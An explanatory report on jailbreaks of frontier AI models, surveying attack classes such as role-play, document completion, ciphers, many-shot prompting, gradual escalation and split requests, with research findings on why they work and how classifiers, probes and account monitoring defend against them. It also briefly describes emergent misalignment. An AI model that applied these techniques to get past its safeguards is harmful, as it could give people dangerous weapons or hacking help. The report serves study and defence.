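# Jailbreaks and emergent behaviour as routes to dangerous capability in frontier AI models

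## What are safeguards, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing an essay, debugging software or answering a question about virology. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text, computer code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. The knowledge and skills that make them useful to chemists, doctors and programmers could also help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers want to know how much danger a jailbreak creates, and whether a model could give the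 same dangerous help without an attacker, through behaviour that nobody planned.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Developers and governments worry most about models helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, or CBRNE when explosives are included) and with offensive cyber work, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

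One formal US government designation for frontier models depends only on their cyber capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

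Harmful and harmless knowledge can't be clearly separated in biology or cybersecurity. Knowledge or skill that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked.

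In cybersecurity, the same task can be a crime or ordinary professional work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which professional testers routinely do with the system owner's permission. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is more useful for defence than attack, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who authorised the work, and a user can claim both in a typed request without proving either.

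Which capabilities count as dangerous also changes over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but does not want to stop it from finding the rest. The company is testing for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. As rival models improve, a task can stop counting as dangerous even though the model that performs it has not changed.

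### What a model can do and what it shows

A model may have a capability that its users never see. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has this skill too, but if a member of the public asks it for that kind of work, the safeguards block the request and send it to a weaker model.

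A change in safeguards can also quickly change how much of a model's knowledge users see. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules of Fable 5's biology safeguards, which let people see far more of the model's biology knowledge than they could in June. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted.

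Capabilities can also stay hidden simply because testers have not given the model the most effective instructions and tools. Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving only the instructions and tools around it, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A poor score on a test of dangerous capability may therefore understate what the model can do.

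### The layers of protection

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. So developers combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. This strategy is called defence in depth.

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check what the user sends and what the model produces, and block what they judge harmful.
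- Other monitors read the model's written reasoning before it answers, or look for warning signs in its internal signals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
- Account monitoring searches a user's activity for patterns of misuse and can end in a ban.
- Restricted access reserves the most capable or least guarded version for people whom the developer has vetted.

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail independently, but they may not. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that systems for detecting harmful exchanges can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

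A classifier can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and a developer can choose which mistake to prefer. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It set a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Most of these layers sit outside the model, so the developer can't enforce them once other people have their own copy. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). They can then run the model without the outside layers and cheaply remove its refusal training.

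### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. A school might set up a tutoring program to withhold the answers to its exam papers and, as a safety margin, to block general questions about any topic due to come up in an exam. A pupil who gets the program to explain long division has found a minor jailbreak, because the request fell within the safety margin and the explanation gave away no exam answers. A phrasing that produces the answer to question 7 of one geography paper but fails on everything else is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific harmful behaviour and little more. A universal jailbreak would be a single reusable phrasing that produced the answers to most questions on most papers.

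Real cases are harder to classify. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It then found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and it classed the bypass as minor. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's label is fair if the bypass is judged by uplift, but less clearly so if it is judged by the type of task, since the company's own list places exploit development under high-risk dual use.

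Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, saying it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Hackers have an interest in calling a result a jailbreak and companies have an interest in denying it, so it helps to check exactly what the model produced.

"Universal" has no agreed threshold either. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. The UK AI Security Institute requires an attack to work "across a range of malicious requests" for a given model, and Anthropic requires it to unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. An attack that worked on 60% of harmful biology requests would not be universal by FAR.AI's definition but might well be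 by the Institute's.

Both FAR.AI and the Institute look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that people can measure and fix the failures. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or of attempts on which an attack obtains the harmful answer. They may use a static attack, which they set in advance, or an adaptive one, which changes in response to what the target does.

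### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in the usual form of prompt injection it is a third party, and the user is often the victim. The third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads the text while working follows them as if they were a command. It might, for instance, forward a person's private mail to a stranger. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with the AI as the one deceived. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker writes the user's whole prompt, while an injector can alter only the outside data that the system takes in.

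The terms are not always used that way. NIST also recognises *direct* prompt injection, in which the user does the injecting. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse, and an injection by its method, which is to override the trusted instructions of an application or a user. By these definitions, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak. Hidden text in a web page that made an assistant produce forbidden content would count as both. For weapons, it is still more practical to distinguish the two by who the attacker is, since the person who wants the help will normally be the one typing.

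### When a bypass matters

A successful jailbreak can still produce nothing useful. It matters only if the model has the dangerous capability, the safeguards fail, the answer is accurate, and the user can act on it.

An attack success rate mostly measures how often safeguards fail. In reporting its own results, the UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice.

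The manipulation that gets a request past the safeguards may also make the model's answer less accurate. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. The loss is not always large. The Institute's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

How much a model's answers help also depends on the user. A correct answer is of little use to someone who lacks the training or equipment to follow it, and if a model mixes good answers with bad ones, the user has to tell them apart. The Institute compared non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol (a set of step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus with non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing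 a feasible protocol does not show that someone could carry it out, but the Institute also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to consult.

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, an attack gets past its safeguards on 80% of requests, half of the resulting answers are correct, and one user in five could carry them out. The attack would then produce usable help on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%, of requests. This illustrative calculation is too simple, because attackers can try again and the factors are linked. A more capable model tends to give more accurate answers and can also tailor its instructions to the user's level of knowledge, so a gain in capability can make several of these conditions easier to meet.

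### Emergent behaviour

An emergent capability is a skill that appears as models improve, although nobody specifically trained for it or foresaw it. Bengio and colleagues add that such skills are hard to predict even with full information about how the developer trained the model.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task. For example, a model given extra training on insecure computer code may start to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

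Unlike emergent capability and emergent misalignment, a jailbreak requires someone who deliberately tries to get past the safeguards. An emergent capability changes what the model can do. The safeguards may still hold, but a later jailbreak can then release more. Emergent misalignment changes how the model tends to behave, and could in principle lead it to give dangerous help to a user who never tried to get past the safeguards. That help would still have to get past a separate classifier if the developer runs one.

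## What kinds of jailbreak are known, and why do they work?

Most explanations of why jailbreaks work go back to 2023, when *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt) attributed jailbreaks to two flaws in safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still sort attacks by these two flaws.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can set them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely piece of text. Wei and colleagues call this conflict "competing objectives".

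The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, counting any on-topic answer as compliance, whether or not it was accurate. When they got the model to begin its answer eagerly, it complied with 22% of the requests. When it began with a plain greeting instead, the figure was 6%, close to the 3% with no attack. This makes sense if the model is continuing text as it first learned to, because in ordinary writing a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic yes.

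Mismatched generalisation means that a model's skills extend further than its safety training. A model first learns from text that includes rare languages, computer code and odd formats, but the examples used to train it to refuse cover much less ground. It may therefore refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in a language or format that those examples didn't cover.

Wei and colleagues did not expect bigger models to fix either flaw. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, whatever the model's size. Making models bigger could worsen mismatched generalisation, because safety training has to cover each new skill they gain. GPT-3.5 usually failed to understand requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. GPT-4 understood them and answered some that it would have refused in English. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be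 as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### How well do the two causes still fit?

There is now some direct evidence for the competing-objectives explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a jailbreak in which a word puzzle led Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out a dangerous word and begin giving bomb-making instructions. The researchers found internal signals that push the model to finish a sentence grammatically and consistently. These signals kept the answer going even after the model had detected that it should refuse, and it refused only in the next sentence. This was a single example, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

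In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on small open-weight models that bears on both causes. It relies on an earlier finding that one pattern in a model's internal activity tracks whether a request is harmful, and another tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers found each pattern by taking the difference between the model's average activity on 300 harmful prompts and on 300 harmless ones. They then measured how strongly three successful jailbreaks activated each pattern before the model began its reply.

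A role-play attack set off the harm pattern but suppressed the refusal pattern. That looks like competing objectives, where the model registers the danger but something else outweighs it. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both patterns, so the model's internal activity looked much like its response to a harmless prompt, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Neither cause neatly explains the third attack, which rewords the request. It suppressed the harm pattern while the refusal pattern stayed active, and the model complied anyway. In all three cases, the harm pattern came back once the models had begun to answer, though more weakly for code.

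Both causes concern the model itself, but many leading models now also have classifiers around them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system in which one classifier read only the model's answers. Attackers got the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words. Some of these substitutions make sense only to someone who has also seen the question, so more training would not have fully solved the problem. A safeguard's partial view of the exchange is best treated as a third cause, and it matters more as developers rely more on safeguards outside the model.

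The 2023 warning about scale has held up fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on frontier models, Davies credited recent gains in robustness mainly to the effort companies had put into safeguards. More capable models resisted only a little better. Reasoning, in which a model works through a request in writing before it answers, seems to help more. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to notice a trick and a monitor has more text to check. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads their organisation, was until recently pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI for maximum harm. The episode links his change of mind to the rise of reasoning.

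### The building blocks of an attack

The same few causes can produce an enormous number of attacks. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI broke publicly known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks of four kinds.

- The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, and each can work as an attack by itself. One of them presents an invented technical document with a gap where the forbidden content would go.
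- The 21 augmentations strengthen an attack without carrying the request. They include giving the model a persona, claiming authority and planting examples of earlier compliance.
- The 17 transformations change the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, so that safety training or a classifier is less likely to recognise it.
- The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer, for instance to ask for more detail.

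An attacker picks a core strategy and adds blocks of the other kinds. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which allows 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Pairing those with the 23 core strategies gives about 48 million, and transformations and follow-ups multiply the total again. Timm and colleagues excluded combinations that make no sense and allowed only one transformation at a time, because several at once tend to produce text that the model cannot parse. They still counted more than 100 million variants, too many for any developer to block one by one.

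An attacker can also place the blocks outside the user's message, in the system prompt (standing instructions that carry more weight than the user's), the record of earlier messages, or the results from tools such as a web search. Wei and colleagues had assumed an attacker who could type into a chat window but could not alter the system prompt or the record.

Timm and colleagues took most of their blocks from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of a well-known attack while the underlying mechanism still works. FAR.AI built its attacks almost entirely from known classes, so the weaknesses it found were almost certain to belong to known classes too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents it as good news that they all do, and that each class already has a defence.

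### Static and adaptive attacks

All of FAR.AI's attacks were static. FAR.AI calls an attack adaptive, or "dynamic", only if the attacker repeatedly adjusts it to the live target, for example by reading a refusal and trying a different approach. An attack is still static if another AI model rewrites the request once without seeing how the target responds. A conversation of several turns is also static if the attacker fixed every turn in advance.

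Other researchers define adaptive attacks differently. Wei and colleagues reported an "adaptive attack" that succeeded on all 32 of their requests, but they counted a request as answered if any of 28 attacks had worked on it. Under FAR.AI's definition, those 28 attacks are static.

Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks tend to stall. Surviving a static test is therefore a minimum requirement, as FAR.AI also says. Adaptive attacks take far more resources, because the attacker has to keep querying the live target.

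### Role-play and fiction

A language model can write in the voice of almost any character, because it learned from text by and about so many of them. The helpful assistant is one of these characters, and developers strengthen it in later training. In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to speak as another character, such as a villain in a story, who would have no reason to refuse.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied how firmly models keep to the assistant character. They had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles each, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly along one scale, which measured how closely they resembled the assistant. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end of this scale, it became more willing to take on other identities completely. The success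 of role-play jailbreaks also depended on the model's position on the scale. They concluded that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. Some conversations with emotionally vulnerable users caused a similar drift without an attacker.

Role-play is mainly a problem for refusal training. Lu and colleagues countered it by keeping models' activity within its normal range along the same scale, which reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful role-play, but this carries risks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and other kinds of attack still worked. Role-play is less of a problem for a classifier that reads the answer, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous when a fictional character gives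 them.

### Completing a document or a program

A language model writes by continuing the text before it. A completion attack presents the harmful content as the missing part of a text, such as a manual or a computer program, so that supplying it looks like finishing a task.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this weakness inside two small, older open-weight models by studying attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the researchers switched off certain heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads.

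They then amplified the heads in one of the models, Llama 2. Amplifying three safety heads to five times their normal strength cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is good evidence that continuation and refusal compete, at least in models of that size. However, the researchers cut every answer off after 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so they measured whether the models began to comply, not whether the full answers would have been useful.

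Refusal training has to interrupt the model's most basic way of working here, and if the model doesn't refuse at the start of its answer, it may not refuse later. Chua and colleagues tried to make later refusal more likely by training small models so that the harm pattern and the refusal pattern would switch on together, both when the model reads a request and while it writes the answer. This cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on their Llama model by more than three quarters, without reducing general ability. A separate classifier that checks the answer as it appears also makes it possible to stop a harmful answer after the model has begun writing it.

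### Claimed authority

An attacker may claim to be a medical specialist or a security expert, or imitate an official policy that permits the request. This can work because the model can't check such claims. Many of them are true, so a model that ignored them all would be useless to many professionals.

Developers respond by training models to give the system prompt and the developer's instructions priority over the user's, so a user should not be able to lift a restriction by announcing new rules. Timm and colleagues recommend strengthening this order of priority. They also note that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than the user's words, which gives attackers another method of attack.

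An order of priority determines who may change the rules, but confirming that a user really is a doctor requires vetting outside the conversation.

A model can refuse some requests whoever the user claims to be, because the information itself is harmful. FAR.AI wrote half of its test requests to be of this kind, and asked outside experts whether anyone could reframe them innocently without changing their substance. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with industrial and educational ones. Claims of authority are hardest to handle in such areas and in dual-use cyber work.

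### Encoding, translation and images

Disguises are common in attacks on well-defended systems. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks collected in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied on ciphers, and most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Translating a request or putting its words into a picture works on the same principle. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of the causes described in 2023 to models that take images as well as text.

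Mismatched generalisation can affect two safeguards at once. The model can read a disguised request but has had little training in refusing one, and a smaller classifier may be unable to read it at all. The form of the answer matters too. GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests when Wei and colleagues encoded only the question, 6% when they encoded only the answer, and 34% when they encoded both. They took this to mean that the part of an answer the model has already written can help trigger a refusal if it is readable.

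Timm and colleagues advise developers to use filters that can decode common encodings and extract text from images. But a powerful model will probably always be able to decode more disguised messages than a small filter can. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Monitors that use the model's internal signals avoid part of this problem, because the model has to work out what a message means before it can answer it properly. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, these monitors seemed to detect different warning signs than separate classifiers did, and the two worked better together than either alone.

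### Planted examples and very long contexts

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without extra training. A model that sees a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. An attacker can exploit this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. With enough of them, the model follows the pattern despite its safety training. The attack became practical as developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

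Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the danger grows in a small open-weight model as the number of examples increases. They used a score that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to a harmful answer. In line with earlier work, they found that the score follows a power law. With *n* examples, it is proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, so every doubling of *n* cuts the score by the same fraction, which depends on α.

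Earlier research had suggested that extra safety training raises the starting score but leaves α unchanged, in which case a long enough prompt would always succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery got a more hopeful result by training the model on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and planted exchanges followed by a proper refusal. This made α much smaller, and on several sets of requests the downward trend disappeared. The original model was highly vulnerable to the longest attacks, but the retrained model almost never complied. It also refused fewer harmless requests.

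A simpler defence is for the company running a model to strip from the user's input the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Attackers can imitate the markers, but the imitations worked less well in tests, and combining this defence with retraining gave the best protection. The model tested could take in only about 8,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that on one set of requests the attack might begin to work again at about 32,000 tokens. Today's frontier models accept far longer prompts than that, so the defence still needs testing at their scale.

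### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also start from an innocent topic and approach a harmful request in small steps. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, point out that each turn looks harmless on its own, so a defence that checks one turn at a time will struggle to detect the attack. The model's own earlier answers add to the problem, because once a conversation looks like legitimate work, the model tends to keep treating it that way. They call this contextual inertia, and saw it again when they slipped a harmful action into a legitimate task the model was doing with tools. They report a very high failure rate but do not say how many trials they ran, so the tendency is more credible than the exact figure.

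The natural defence is to judge the whole conversation, and Timm and colleagues recommend filters that take its history into account. This can still be difficult, because a chemistry student's questions also become more specific as a conversation goes on, and the classifier has to identify when they go beyond ordinary curiosity.

### Split tasks and automated search

Some attackers scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and have the model put them together. Cunningham and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack. Anthropic's earlier system was vulnerable because the request reached its input classifier only in fragments, and its output classifier could miss the answer if the attacker disguised that too.

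Anthropic's newer classifier reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. The pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in a system with this kind of classifier, but the comparison is based on only 13 weaknesses in the old system and two in the new one.

A more patient attacker could ask for the parts in separate conversations and assemble them by hand. No single exchange would contain the whole harmful answer, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have little to detect. Account monitoring could look for a pattern over days or weeks, but the attacker could spread the questions across several accounts or several companies' models. However, the attacker would have to know how to divide the task and fit the answers together, which takes some of the expertise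 the model was supposed to supply.

In automated search, software does the attacker's trial and error, using feedback from the live system. This can be particularly hard for classifiers to withstand, but it takes many attempts, which account monitoring may detect.

### Combining the blocks

The strongest attacks usually combine several of these classes. In 2023, Wei and colleagues' best combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of their 32 requests, far more than its main techniques did separately. One likely reason is that different techniques overcome different obstacles. For example, a disguise may get a request past a classifier while a persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

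Another explanation, from Shida and colleagues, is that several demanding instructions at once overload the model's safety reasoning. They tested combinations of three well-known techniques on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One technique alone produced harmful content in one of seven categories, and the best pair did so in five. Adding the third technique brought no improvement. They also attribute the result to mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training had covered the techniques singly but not together. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. It used 70 prompts and tested only one technique alone, so it shows little more than that a combination can succeed where one of its parts mostly fails.

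In FAR.AI's much larger test, software assembled 1,000 variants at random from the 67 blocks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The expert's set was half the size but yielded 6 to 13 times as many universal jailbreaks in the two most vulnerable models. Both sets used the 23 core strategies about equally, so the expert's advantage had to come from choosing what to add to them.

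The expert had relied on a small number of effective blocks. Timm and colleagues measured each block's contribution by comparing the success rates of random variants with and without it. The expert's favourite blocks all raised the success rate, while many of the blocks the expert left out made no difference or lowered it. Some blocks helped against both vulnerable models in every domain, but others helped in one domain and lowered the success rate in another.

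The expert's attacks mostly exposed the same weak points as the random ones, only more sharply. Timm and colleagues paired each of the two vulnerable models with each of the five domains tested, then ranked the ten pairs by how often each set of attacks succeeded. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could therefore use cheap random testing to find where an expert is likely to do the most damage. But both sets of attacks came from the same 67 blocks, and the red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so some of the agreement was to be expected. An expert who could invent new blocks or adapt to the target's responses might find weaknesses that random testing missed.

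## How do developers try to stop jailbreaks, and what does it cost?

Known attacks have too many variants to block one by one, so developers check requests and answers for dangerous content, whatever trick the attacker used. These checks use computing power and also stop many people who mean no harm.

### How a request travels through a protected system

The details differ between companies, but a request to a well-protected model goes through roughly these steps.

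1. The model reads the request and may refuse it, as its training has taught it to.
2. A fast, cheap check covers every conversation. It clears most of them and passes on anything suspicious.
3. A slower, more accurate check examines only what the fast check passed on.
4. If the slow check finds a problem, the system blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model.
5. Later, automated systems and sometimes human reviewers look at the account's history, and the company may restrict or ban the user.

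These steps overlap in practice. Some checks begin before the model writes anything and others run while it writes, so an answer may stop halfway.

The last step matters because someone planning a biological attack would probably need tailored help at many stages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore worries more about persistent attempts than about a single answer that slips past one layer, and it relies on frequent refusals and bans to slow an attacker down.

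### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's main design, Constitutional Classifiers, is named after its constitution, a written set of rules about what a classifier should block and allow. AI models use the rules to write many example conversations, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic then trains the classifier, a small language model, on these examples to tell the two apart. To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and train it again.

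The trained classifier gives each conversation a score, and engineers choose the score at which it flags a conversation. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

The original system, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement that evaluates the whole exchange. This made attacks harder to disguise, but the first version used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the main one. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements,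 this cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4.

They saved still more by using a probe for the fast check. A probe is a simple formula that reads the protected model's own activations, the internal signals that the model computes anyway. For each token, it calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The answer, *p*, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

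A probe has to score an answer before the model has finished writing it, but the training labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving most weight in training to the points where the probe gave its highest scores for harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it.

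In the finished system, the probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, which scores them too. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more, to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic tested it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It needed about one fortieth of the computing power of the first whole-exchange classifier, and 3.5% of what the older pair needed. If the older pair still added about 23% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

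Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the redesign, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic. The redesign did more to cut costs and resist attacks. The average also doesn't show who gets refused. Most users never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

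### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's system for its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, also combines a fast check with a slow one. Its fast check looks for certain topics, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. If a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the system passes it to the slow check, a "safety reasoner", which is a language model trained to sort answers into categories of threat. The system blocks any answer in a high-risk category. Checking for topics probably sends more harmless conversations to the slow check, but an attacker can't avoid it just by sounding innocent and would have to hide the subject itself.

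OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers work on the same principle as Anthropic's probes. If the model's internal signals suggest it is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the text while a separate check runs, then resumes if the check finds nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult conversations. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Checking prompts alone caught 87.7% of the biology cases, and checking answers alone caught 89.7%. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, and the two checks failed independently, both would miss only 1.3% of biology cases (0.123 × 0.103). The actual miss rate was 5.2%, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same cases. OpenAI tries to limit such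 overlap elsewhere in the system by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

OpenAI kept these layers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and made the model itself better at refusing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. The monitors also process more context for these accounts, which should help them detect a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts.

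When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI may review it, restrict it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban them. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give each user an identifier, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

Some monitoring takes more compute than a probe. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, even if the user has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this carries a "significant compute cost".

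### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of a million conversations about biology are harmful, and that a check catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would catch 9 or 10 of the harmful conversations, but it would also flag about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,990). Only about one flag in 530 would be correct, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

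Now add a slow check that catches 96% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Sent to the slow check | Harmful conversations stopped, on average | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | none | 9.5 | 5,000 |
| Same fast check, then slow check | about 5,000 | 9.1 | 50 |
| More suspicious fast check, then slow check | about 50,000 | 9.5 | 500 |

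In the middle row, the slow check removes 99% of the false alarms. It also lets a few more harmful conversations through, because it wrongly clears some that the fast check flagged and can't catch any that the fast check missed. Developers can compensate by making the fast check flag more conversations, since a flag no longer means a refusal. In the last row, the fast check catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The system then stops as many harmful conversations as the original check did alone, with a tenth of the false alarms. It still stops about 50 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

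A 1% error rate would be harder to maintain in a real slow check, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that look most dangerous.

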